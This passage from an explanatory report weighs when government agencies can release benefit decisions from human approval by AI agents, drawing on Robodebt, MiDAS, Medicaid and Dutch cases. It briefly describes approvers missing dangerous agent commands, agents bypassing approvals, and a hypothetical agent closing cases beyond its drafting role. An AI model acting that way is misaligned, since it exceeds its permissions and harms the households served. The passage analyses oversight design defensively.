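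Software can also check the agent. In the test with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so a human approver would have added very little to the automated check in that test. A human may add more in a benefits office, where an official can know something about a household that isn't in any software system, and where a mistaken termination of benefits is rarely as obvious as a dangerous command.

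The participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews asked for two simpler things, guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were correct. The rent-benefit agency could provide both by writing down what counts as a reliable wage match and telling its official whenever a household wins an appeal against a termination she approved. This feedback would be incomplete because many households never appeal. The interviewees also put their employers' interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so the guidance has to make clear that the agency wants its officials to find mistakes.

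Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to show that its form of oversight works, publish the evidence and obtain public approval. He doesn't want agencies to respond to weak oversight by letting the software decide alone. If the rent-benefit official caught only 20 of 150 errors in a trial, the agency would have to improve the agent or her review before relying on either, or have officials decide terminations without the agent's advice.

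## What happened when agencies took people out of decisions?

Removing officials from decisions can do more harm than keeping officials who miss errors. Agencies in Australia and the United States let software claim debts, make fraud findings and end health coverage, and its errors harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Swedish agencies automate many more decisions, and their auditors found that this works fairly well. In the Netherlands, families were harmed even though officials took part in the decisions. Removing people was therefore only one of several causes of the harm.

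### Robodebt in Australia

Australia reduces income support as a recipient's earnings rise, and the law bases each payment on what the recipient actually earned in that fortnight (two-week period). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post that reprints the overview of the official inquiry's report, describes how the Department of Human Services used to look for overpayments. The department compared the earnings recipients had declared with those employers had reported to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious differences. Before the department could claim a debt, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, required the employer to supply more exact records.

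The government wanted to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed about 43 years, and the expected savings depended on keeping them out of most cases. Under the new scheme, soon known as Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain any difference between the income they had reported and their employer's figure. If a recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. It then claimed a debt for every fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit received.

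Suppose a shop worker earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaging turns this into A$750 for every fortnight of the year. She would appear to have hidden A$750 a fortnight while she was out of work, and she would receive an automated demand to repay some of her benefit.

The scheme also moved the burden of proof from officers to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe a debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off them to push people online. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Some recipients first heard of their debt from a debt collector. By late January 2017, the department had used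 averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the government's complaints investigator, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

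The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics. Recipients couldn't see what was wrong because the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. When tribunal members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, the department corrected those individual cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. Few people noticed because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level.

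Recipients, journalists and welfare groups had exposed the errors by January 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government announced it would stop claiming debts from averaged data alone.

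A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt (Jenkins 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It later agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion (TRT World, *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*). The government had expected Robodebt and related measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

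The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, open their rules to independent experts and give people a clear path to review. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. Carney, a former tribunal member who criticized averaging while the scheme was running, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the commission protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

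### Fraud findings in Michigan

Unemployment agencies usually have staff decide whether a claimant committed fraud, since a wrong entry on a form may be an honest mistake. In late 2013, Michigan began letting a computer system called MiDAS make that judgment. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

MiDAS had much the same flaw as Robodebt. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72 percent of the fraud findings it had reversed by then to averaged wages. The agency had spread a claimant's pay evenly over a three-month quarter. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and was then laid off, averaging gave her $600 for each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked during the seven weeks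 when she claimed benefits.

People struggled to contest these findings because they often didn't know what they had supposedly done wrong. Michigan's Auditor General concluded in April 2016 that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The station had already reported on innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The US Department of Labor also disallowed using averaged wages to show that someone had worked.

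The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decision back to trained staff. It then reviewed old cases and found that 93 percent of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Partway through a later review of 28,000 cases, the agency had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5 percent. The 93 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every fraud finding from those years, though even the lower rate is terrible for an accusation of fraud. In 2022 the state paid $20 million to settle a class action, according to Bridge Michigan.

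### Medicaid renewals in 2023

Medicaid, which US states run under federal rules, covers health care for people with low incomes. States must regularly check whether people still qualify. They first try to renew coverage using data they already hold, and ask for forms only if that fails. Automatic renewal helps families because they can't lose coverage for failing to return a form. It also lets the system decide whom it can renew without requiring a caseworker to look at the file first.

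States had paused these checks for three years during the pandemic. When they resumed in 2023, many state systems tested whole households, although federal rules require a separate test for each person. Children qualify at higher incomes than adults, so a mother may earn slightly too much for her own coverage but not for that of her two children. The state should then renew the children's coverage automatically and ask only about her. InsuranceNewsNet's *500K have Medicaid coverage restored after computer problem fixed* explains that some systems instead flagged the entire household and ended everyone's coverage if nobody replied.

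In the records, such a case would look like a family that hadn't returned its form. It would also be one among millions, since 7,257,058 people were due for renewal in September 2023 alone, according to CMS's *National Summary of Outcomes of Medicaid and CHIP Unwinding-Related Renewals*. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, identified the fault while monitoring the states. In an August 2023 letter, it warned them that household-level renewals might be removing eligible people (CMS, 2023).

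The repair took weeks. By September 21, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had acknowledged the problem, and about 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. HealthPayerIntelligence's *CMS Pauses Medicaid Disenrollments, Reviving Coverage for 500K People* reported that CMS told all 30 jurisdictions to pause terminations over missing paperwork unless they could ensure that eligible people kept their coverage. Even so, a family without insurance for a few weeks may have put off a doctor's visit or received a bill it couldn't pay.

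### The Netherlands, where officials took part

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is an exception because the tax authority kept its officials in the decisions. An algorithm helped select parents for scrutiny, but according to Associated Press coverage of a parliamentary inquiry, government officials assessed the claims and wrongly labeled thousands of parents fraudsters.

The officials worked under a very harsh policy. From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). The authority also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. It stopped parents' allowances without giving reasons and demanded thousands of euros back, which left many families in serious financial trouble.

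Other institutions could have corrected the authority but didn't. *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (Dutch News, 2020) reports that the inquiry concluded ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. The public learned of the scandal in 2018, about six years after the policy began. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that a second inquiry found the government had acted illegally and could do so again.

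Compensating victims has led to new errors. The finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to each of at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials, according to a newspaper's findings reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The newspaper relied on seven unnamed sources and internal documents, so the number may change. Victims may be hard to identify because many separate judgments caused the harm. Australia could look for every debt calculated by averaging, but no single formula identifies a parent whom an official treated unfairly.

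### Sweden, where automation mostly worked

Sweden has automated official decisions since the 1970s. In a survey for the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), 13 agencies reported making 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them, or 82 percent, without human involvement. None of the agencies used AI to automate these decisions.

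The auditors examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits for drivers. They found that people received decisions faster. Administrative costs had fallen in all three areas, but the auditors could attribute the fall to automation only for parental benefit. Treatment had also become more equal, because every case went through the same automatic checks and the agencies used the same criteria to select cases for a manual check.

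It is much less clear how often the decisions were correct. The audit's summary gives no error or appeal rate, and the agencies had monitored fully automated decisions only to a limited extent. Their manual checks of cases with a high risk of fraud or error were also inadequate. Swedish automation was fast and cheap, but nobody can compare its accuracy with Michigan's. Finnish Customs has a more cautious design, which automates almost all decisions but leaves most refusals to officials, though we can't infer its error rate from that design either.

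Later findings about Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, which pays parental benefit, justify some of this caution. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) found that old income data had led the agency to set some benefits too low. Old data would be as likely to cause errors if an official made the decision as if a script did. The auditors also found that nobody clearly had overall responsibility for these income decisions and that the agency's quality monitoring was incomplete.

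The choice of cases for a closer look can be unfair too. In a 2018 review, an independent supervisory body examined the risk scores that the agency gave parents who claimed an allowance for time off work. It concluded that the scoring model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained data behind the review.

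### Would an approving official have stopped the failures?

The four failures had different combinations of causes.

| Case | Rule | Data | Check by a person | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful averaging | Yearly totals used for fortnightly payments | Removed from most cases | The department ignored the wider meaning of rulings |
| MiDAS | Averaging that federal officials disallowed | Quarterly totals used for weekly benefits | Removed from automatic findings | Poor explanations made findings hard to contest |
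| Medicaid renewals | Lawful, but the software departed from it | Often good enough to renew the children | None needed at the automatic step | Available before coverage ended, but families had to request them |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Harsh and partly unlawful | Small form errors treated as signs of fraud | Officials took part | Courts failed to protect parents |

An official who had to approve Robodebt's averages under the scheme's instructions would probably have approved most of them. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which officers took part, and it still used tax data to claim a debt when a recipient didn't respond. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, however, thought the Royal Commission's key message was that "There should have been a human in the loop".

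Officers following the older procedure would have caught many of the false debts, because they had to get better records from the employer first. But by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. It could either investigate the most suspicious cases properly or pursue all of them cheaply. The Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money, so the department had little to gain from pursuing the rest.

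In Michigan, an official who saw only the averaged wages would have seen false evidence. The later review worked better partly because the agency reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Under Robodebt, by contrast, missing evidence led to a debt. Resolving missing evidence in the person's favor doesn't require another approval step, and it would have protected many of the people who never saw their letters.

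The Medicaid error was easier for a person to catch. A caseworker who saw each family member's age, income and income limit would probably have noticed that the children still qualified. If her screen showed only "no reply received", she would have had no reason to object. States could also have found the fault before it hurt anyone by testing the system with an invented family whose parent was above the adult limit and whose child was below the child limit. This test costs far less than paying someone to approve millions of renewals.

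The Dutch case is the clearest evidence against relying on approval alone. If officials believe that a missing signature is a sign of fraud, and their superiors and the courts agree, requiring officials to approve more decisions won't help parents. Better appeals might have helped, but only if a reviewer could reject the policy's assumptions. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) criticized an automated assessment in Australia that doesn't allow this. A reviewer can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again.

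### Which lessons apply to AI agents?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Medicaid systems were scripts that applied fixed rules, so these cases don't show how often an AI agent would make mistakes. But some of their causes don't depend on the technology. If the rent-benefit agency tells an agent to average wages unlawfully, the agent can carry out the instruction as widely as a script could. The agency's plan to rely on wage records would also be risky if eligibility depends on monthly income but employers report quarterly totals. If the agent treats an unanswered letter as proof, households that have moved will lose their benefit.

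An agent could avoid some of these failures. It could write to employers for exact pay records, as Australian officers once did, and handle many more cases than they could. It could also read a recipient's message that she had worked for only six weeks and ask for evidence, whereas Robodebt's software would have averaged her income. This would restore some of the investigation that the department gave up to save money. The five cases don't show whether an agent would investigate accurately.

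An AI agent's errors may be harder to repair than a script's, however. Once an agency finds the faulty rule in a script, it can search for everyone affected. An agent's errors may not follow any single rule, which is closer to the problem the Dutch government faced with its officials' decisions. To find the affected households later, the agency would need to have kept a record of the evidence and the agent's action in each case.

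Robodebt's notices gave no explanation, but an AI agent could explain the same false debt fluently and politely, and some people would pay because the explanation sounded right. A debt notice therefore needs to include specific wages and dates, just as a notice ending a benefit does.

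## How do agencies choose which steps to release from approval?

Releasing a step from approval means letting an agent carry it out without waiting for an official. Before an agency does this, it needs reasons specific to that step, such as how much harm a mistake would do and whether an official would have caught it. Savings alone are not enough, because removing officials can save money whether or not software can safely carry out the step alone. The Australian government, for example, kept officers out of most Robodebt cases because the scheme's savings depended on it.

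### What officials want

Ankur Saini, the US Transportation Department technology chief, called the human in the loop a limiting factor because of the volume of work. In May 2026 he cited the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees trucking companies and handles about 500,000 inspections a year, FedScoop reported. The agency thinks many fraudulent carriers still escape its checks. An agent could speed up inspections by asking carriers for documents. Saini would let agents make only what he called "benign decisions", because the government has to be able to explain its decisions.

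If each inspection led to one document request and an official took two minutes to approve it, 500,000 approvals would take about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly nine full-time jobs. That is a lot of work for a step that seldom harms anyone, but it is not impossible. Saini's argument therefore depends more on the decisions being benign than on their number.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, gave a different reason in October. He called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left too few people to do it. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, according to Will. He would not give an agent his own access rights and thinks today's models are too immature to run without strong safeguards, MeriTalk reported.

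Rojas's safeguards mostly address security. They limit which systems an agent can reach, but they don't show whether its decisions are right. An agent with permission to end benefits can end the wrong household's benefit without exceeding that permission.

Other officials want to keep people involved. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection says a human must always be in the loop, and also worries about security, including leaks of law enforcement data. Melody Bell of the Energy Department told the May conference that her office would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert of CMS, the Medicaid agency, said its work was too complex for humans to be replaced. But CMS could keep every employee and still let an agent send reminders without approval, so her statement doesn't show which steps need it.

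Chris Kraft, chief information officer of the Secret Service, told Federal News Network about a compromise in which an agent takes some lower-level actions automatically and recommends higher-level ones for approval, under criteria the agency sets in advance. Saini and Rojas could probably accept this arrangement, and perhaps Swygert could too, but they would still have to agree on which actions are lower-level.

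### What agencies have deployed

Most of the live systems that governments have described answer questions or speed up internal work, and none of the three examples here ends anyone's benefits. Three British police forces use an agent called Bobbi to answer common questions and help people log cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*. GOV.UK Chat, a tool in the British government's app, answers questions from official guidance, according to the UK technology department's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. In the United States, an Army agent cut one cybersecurity workflow from 100 hours to 15, a Pentagon official said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

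Agents that could affect individual cases are mostly at an earlier stage:

- **United States:** The Transportation Department is still considering its inspection agents. America.gov, a new entry point for federal information, opened on September 29, but passport renewals and Medicare enrollment are to come later. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service and also works at CMS, said on November 5 that employees at CMS and its parent department still lacked agents, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*.

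- **United Kingdom:** The government planned to pilot an assistant for job seekers, built with Anthropic, during 2026, according to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The benefits department is also testing a model that selects claims for review, although it is not an agent and staff make every decision on the selected cases.

- **Singapore:** In June, some officials were testing AI Assistant Desk, a personal assistant intended for all 150,000 public officers. The government was also experimenting with agents for license applications and social assistance, as Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026) reported. Trials of agents were continuing in October, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

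- **United Arab Emirates:** The government has introduced some early agents for public services, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. Its much larger plan is to move half of government operations and services to AI agents within two years.

Agencies may be doing more with AI than they publish. Jennifer Rostami of the General Services Administration, which supplies technology to other US agencies, said public inventories of AI uses miss much of the experimentation (MeriTalk, 2026).

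The UAE's plan deserves particular caution because it is so ambitious. The Cabinet approved the strategy on November 25. Its targets include halving the time operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of government output by 90 percent (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). The announcement gives no starting level for accuracy, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it had met that target.

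Whether the UAE can reach its 50 percent target also depends on what counts as moving a service to agents. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a UAE finance company, told Computer Weekly that he thinks the target is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists, especially simple ones with many cases. He is more doubtful about autonomous decisions in complex areas (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*).

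### Criteria for releasing a step

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the clearest official criterion. Under the guide, departments should have a person confirm any agent action that changes something, such as sending a message, spending money or updating a record. They may skip the confirmation only if they can show that the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible".

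Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, instead asks organizations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA wrote this framework for organizations generally, not specifically for government agencies, and updated it on May 20, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Canada's default is safer for a benefits agency because a step the agency forgets to assess still requires approval, whereas under Singapore's approach it could run without approval.

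The standard for AI agents that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published on June 4 gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of actions that need prior approval. Mass notifications need approval because an error in a single letter can reach 50,000 households before anyone objects. The agency also describes an "out-of-the-loop" mode that relies on audits and sampling, but its binding criteria require a human in or on the loop, so Australian agencies should not rely on occasional audits alone.

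These governments emphasize severity and reversibility. An agency also needs to consider the law, how much discretion a step involves, how easily people would notice an error, the number of cases, and whether the person affected gains or loses. The table applies all seven criteria to three steps in the rent-benefit renewal, under the invented regulation that requires an official only for terminations.

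| Criterion | Requesting a payslip | Renewing at the same amount | Ending the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission to release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discretion | Little | None if records settle every condition | Often, as in hardship cases |
| Reversibility | Easy to withdraw | Hard once the household has spent the money | Hard once the rent is late |
| Severity of an error | Low, unless silence ends the benefit | Moderate | High |
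| Detectability | Household may object | Household has little reason to object | Household notices, often too late |
| Volume per year | Up to 50,000 | Up to 47,000 | About 3,000 |
| Grant or denial | Neither | Grant | Denial |
| Result | Release with an official on the loop | Release to a script, in stages | Keep approval |

Legal permission comes first, because an agency can't ignore a rule that an official must decide, however safe the step is or however much releasing it would save. The other criteria need judgment, and some depend on the rest of the process. A payslip request, for example, is low-risk only if the software doesn't end the benefit when a household fails to reply. If it does, the agency should fix that before releasing the request from approval.

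Reversibility has to cover the consequences as well as the record, since reinstating a benefit doesn't cancel an eviction notice.

Decisions to grant a request are usually better candidates for release from approval than denials, but this advantage is partly offset because wrong grants are harder to detect. People often complain about a wrong denial, but few report a payment that is too high. An agency that releases grants therefore has to look for mistakes itself.

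Under the Canadian and Australian guidance, an official would probably have to approve renewals made by an agent, because renewals commit money and concern entitlements. The agency could more easily justify giving routine renewals to a script, because officials can check a script's rules in advance.

Agencies save more by releasing a high-volume step from approval, but a single fault in that step can also harm more people. High volume is therefore a good reason to consider release, but the step still needs testing.

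### A simple cost test

Where the law leaves the choice to the agency, a rough calculation can show whether approval is worth its cost. Approval pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

The letters stand for:

- p: the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong
- d: the share of those errors that the official catches
- L: the loss from each error that takes effect
- c: the cost of reviewing one case, including the delay
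- f: the share of correct outputs that the official wrongly overturns
- M: the loss from each of those mistakes

The left side is the average loss that approval prevents per case, and the right side is the burden of approval, including the harm when an official blocks a correct action.

Suppose the law lets an AI agent reduce a household's rent benefit, and an agency is deciding whether an official should approve each reduction. The agent is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and the official catches 60 percent of its errors. Each review costs $9. A wrong reduction costs the household $200 a month for ten months, or $2,000 in total. The official also blocks 1 percent of correct reductions, and each blocked reduction costs the agency $500 in overpayments.

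Approval then prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $24 a case. It costs $9 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $500, or $13.90 a case, so the agency should keep the approval step.

If households could get a wrong reduction corrected within a month, the loss from each would fall to $200. Approval would then prevent only $2.40 of loss per case and would no longer be worth its $13.90 cost. Quick correction can replace approval for some steps if people notice the error and the agency responds.

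If the loss is again $2,000 but the official catches only 20 percent of the errors, approval prevents an average of $8 in losses per case, which is less than it costs. If the agency removed the official for that reason, the agent's errors would cost households an average of $40 per case.

To decide whether to automate at all, the agency has to compare these options with having an official decide without the agent. The table assumes that her time costs $20 per decision, that she makes a wrong reduction in 0.5 percent of cases, and that she misses justified reductions about as often as the approver blocks them. It leaves out the cost of running the agent.

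| Arrangement | Time and delay | Wrong reductions | Missed correct reductions | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, with approval that catches 60% of errors | $9 | $16 | $4.90 | $29.90 |
| Official without the agent | $20 | $10 | About $5 | About $35 |
| Agent alone | $0 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Agent, with approval that catches 20% of errors | $9 | $32 | $4.90 | $45.90 |

If approval is weak, removing it saves $5.90 a case, but the automated process is worse than having officials decide, with or without approval. The agency should leave the decision with officials until it has improved the agent or the review.

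With these figures, approval is no longer worthwhile if the official catches less than about 35 percent of the errors. Officials could easily fall below that rate, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than 14 percent of an AI agent's dangerous commands.

Approval can also come to cost more than it saves because the agent has improved. If the agent is wrong in only 1 percent of cases and the official still catches 60 percent of its errors, approval prevents $12 of loss per case and costs about $14. The agent alone would then cost $20 a case, compared with $35 for the official. When approval no longer saves more than it costs, the agency has to check whether the agent has become better or the reviewer has become worse, because only a better agent justifies releasing the step from approval.

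### What the test leaves out

Most importantly, the test omits people's rights. If a household is entitled to a hearing or to a decision by an official, the agency must provide it even if the calculation favors software. Even where the law requires neither, savings on 98 correct cases don't help the two households whose benefit the agency wrongly reduced. An agency can use the test to choose among lawful and fair processes, but not to show that a process is fair.

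The household bears most of the loss from a wrong reduction, while the agency pays for the review. A manager who counted only the agency's budget would set L close to zero and release almost every step. Even the $2,000 in the example is too low for a tenant who also faces late fees or eviction.

An average error rate can hide unequal treatment. A rate of 2 percent could mean 1 percent for nine-tenths of households and 11 percent for the rest. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab said earlier tools used by the UK benefits department had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign claimants, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*. An agency should run the test separately for such groups.

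The same researchers found that only 21 percent of the department's reviews identify a payment error. Choosing whom to review therefore carries risk even though staff make the later decision, because about four in five of the people selected go through a stressful review that finds nothing wrong. L has to include this burden.

The test also treats errors as if they happened one at a time. If an employer changes the format of its wage file, an agent could misread thousands of records overnight, and last year's average would not predict it.

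Finally, the formula covers only one kind of check, approval by an official. A script that compares dates of birth might catch most wrong wage matches for a few cents each. The agency should try such checks before assuming that the only alternative to approval is no protection.

### How reliable are agents?

The agency needs to know p, the agent's error rate, but published results rarely include it. Testers often rate an AI agent by the longest task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Some also report the longest task it completes 80 percent of the time, which is considerably shorter. Both measures help track progress, but even an 80 percent success rate is far below what a benefits agency needs. In 50,000 renewals, an agent would fail 10,000 times at that rate and 25,000 times at 50 percent, compared with 1,000 times at the 2 percent error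 rate used above.

However, a failed attempt doesn't always cause harm. One agent might complete 80 percent of its cases correctly and escalate the rest to an official, while another completes all of them and gets 20 percent wrong. Both have a success rate of 80 percent, but only the first is safe enough to consider. An agency should therefore count wrong outcomes and escalations separately.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If a renewal has five steps and the agent performs each correctly 98 percent of the time, it completes only about 90 percent of renewals without an error, assuming errors are independent. To reach 98 percent for the whole renewal, it would have to get each step right about 99.6 percent of the time. This is another reason to remove unnecessary steps and give the arithmetic to a script.

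Governments' own figures don't fill the gap. The police forces using Bobbi said it resolved 82 percent of queries in its first week without an officer stepping in, but that doesn't show how many answers were correct. The Army's figures measure time rather than accuracy. Gleason more usefully suggests that agencies measure whether a service completes real tasks, handles exceptions and escalates to a person when it should. The rent-benefit agency will have to do this with its own cases, because a score on software or office tasks can't show how often an agent will confuse two tenants with the same name.

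### Releasing a step in stages

An agency can measure the agent's error rate before anyone depends on the agent. Canada advises departments to start in a controlled environment and increase an agent's permissions gradually. The UAE has promised to introduce agents in phases, based on continuous assessment of their performance, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The rent-benefit agency could do this in four stages.

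| Stage | What the agent may do | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Reach a conclusion that has no effect, while an official decides without seeing it | How often the agent is wrong, and for whom |
| Approval | Propose an action for an official to approve | How many errors officials catch, and how long they take |
| Supervision of low-risk cases | Act alone if a case meets written conditions | Whether officials can reverse errors in time |
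| Wider release | Act alone in more kinds of case, one at a time | Whether results hold for less familiar cases |

During parallel running, the agency has to test enough cases. If officials recheck 150 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2 percent, because a rate that high would produce 150 clean cases about one time in twenty. The sample should also include difficult cases, since an agent that handles simple payslips correctly may still make mistakes with handwritten letters. Where the agent and the official disagree, a second official should decide which was right, because the first may have made the mistake.

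The approval stage tests both the agent and the official who checks its work. A second official can recheck some of the cases the first one approved, or the agency can plant a few known errors in cases that won't take effect. If the first official misses most of the errors, the agency has no basis for saying that approval made the trial safe.

In the supervision stage, the agency has to set specific conditions for acting without approval. It might let software renew a benefit only if the wage record matches on name and date of birth, the household hasn't moved and the amount doesn't fall. All other cases would still go to an official. The agency must also stop the agent from getting around these limits. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to build safeguards into the decision logic so that AI agents can't bypass approvals, and Singapore's AI Assistant Desk can block actions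 such as deleting files or emailing people outside government.

In a hypothetical example from Canada, a department intends an agent only to draft replies to the public, but some reply actions in the department's case system automatically close the case. During a surge of requests, the agent starts closing cases, and some people don't get complete service. In the better-designed version, the agent has no permission to change a case's status, and it pauses automatically if it triggers a closure. Staff have also tested a simple way to reopen cases.

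The agency should write down its conditions for going back to an earlier stage before the agent starts to act alone. Otherwise, managers who have already counted the savings may explain away the first bad results. It could return a step to approval, or stop the agent, if:

- officials find more errors in rechecked cases than the limit set during the trial

- errors are clearly more common for one group of households

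- the developer changes the model, or the agency changes its data, tools or rules

- the agent tries to do something outside its permissions

- the official accountable for the agent leaves and nobody takes over

The last condition follows Canada's advice to pause an agent when its owner is unclear. If the model or data changes, the agency may only need to repeat the parallel run. It should also have officials occasionally work some cases without the agent, as Canada recommends. This lets the agency compare the agent's work with current human work, and helps staff keep the skills they would need to take the work back.

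### Is a staff shortage a reason to release a step?

A staff shortage changes some parts of the cost test. It raises c, because each approval takes an official away from other cases. The agency should also count the harm done when a backlog leaves eligible families waiting months for rent money. Rojas has a point that agencies can't keep approving everything as if they still had their former staff.

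But a staff shortage doesn't make the agent more accurate, make a wrong decision less harmful, or remove a legal requirement for an official to decide. It can also lower d, because hurried officials catch fewer errors. Canada warns that workload pressure can lead staff to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. An understaffed agency may therefore find that approval is no longer worthwhile because its own cuts have made approval less effective.

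One way to tell a reason for releasing a step from a pressure to release it is to ask whether the agency would still release the step if it had enough staff. It probably would release payslip requests, since officials' approval adds little, so the shortage affects only the timing. If the agency would keep approval of benefit reductions with a full staff, the shortage is a pressure to accept more risk on households' behalf. The agency should say so openly, so that the legislature can decide whether to provide more staff.

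Pressure can also come from targets. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, said government performance would be measured partly by "speed of adoption" and partly by the quality of implementation. A manager judged on speed has a reason to release a step from approval before the trial has finished.

An agency short of staff has better options than releasing risky steps from approval. It can move officials from needless approvals and straightforward renewals to adverse decisions. If there are still too many adverse decisions to review, it can, where the law permits, extend benefits temporarily while officials catch up.

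Staff cuts also make it harder to reverse a release. Suppose the rent-benefit agency has released 47,000 renewals a year from approval and finds a serious fault. If officials had to approve them again at five minutes each, they would need about 325 hours a month, or a little over two full-time staff. If the agency has let those officials go, it must either stop renewals or let a faulty system continue. It should keep enough trained staff to resume approvals, and count their pay as a cost of running the agent.

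## How many automated loops can one official supervise?

When the rent-benefit agency stops requiring approval for a step, it still needs officials to supervise the agents that carry out that step. One official can supervise several agents only because each works by itself most of the time. How many she can supervise depends on how much attention they need and how much she can give. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that a single supervisor can't review every decision a fleet of agents makes, so she has to choose which ones to review.

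For a rough estimate, we can treat each loop as one agent working through its own list of households. The agent escalates any case it can't settle to the official.

### An upper limit from robotics

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to get it working properly again. Each robot therefore takes up a share of the person's time equal to IT/(NT + IT). Dividing all of her time by that share gives the number of robots she can operate:

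N = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each loop runs safely for two hours and then needs six minutes of the official's time. The formula gives a maximum of 120/6 + 1, or 21 loops. She attends to them in turn, and when she has finished with the other 20, two hours have passed and the first needs her again. If a better screen cut each intervention to four minutes, the maximum would rise to 31.

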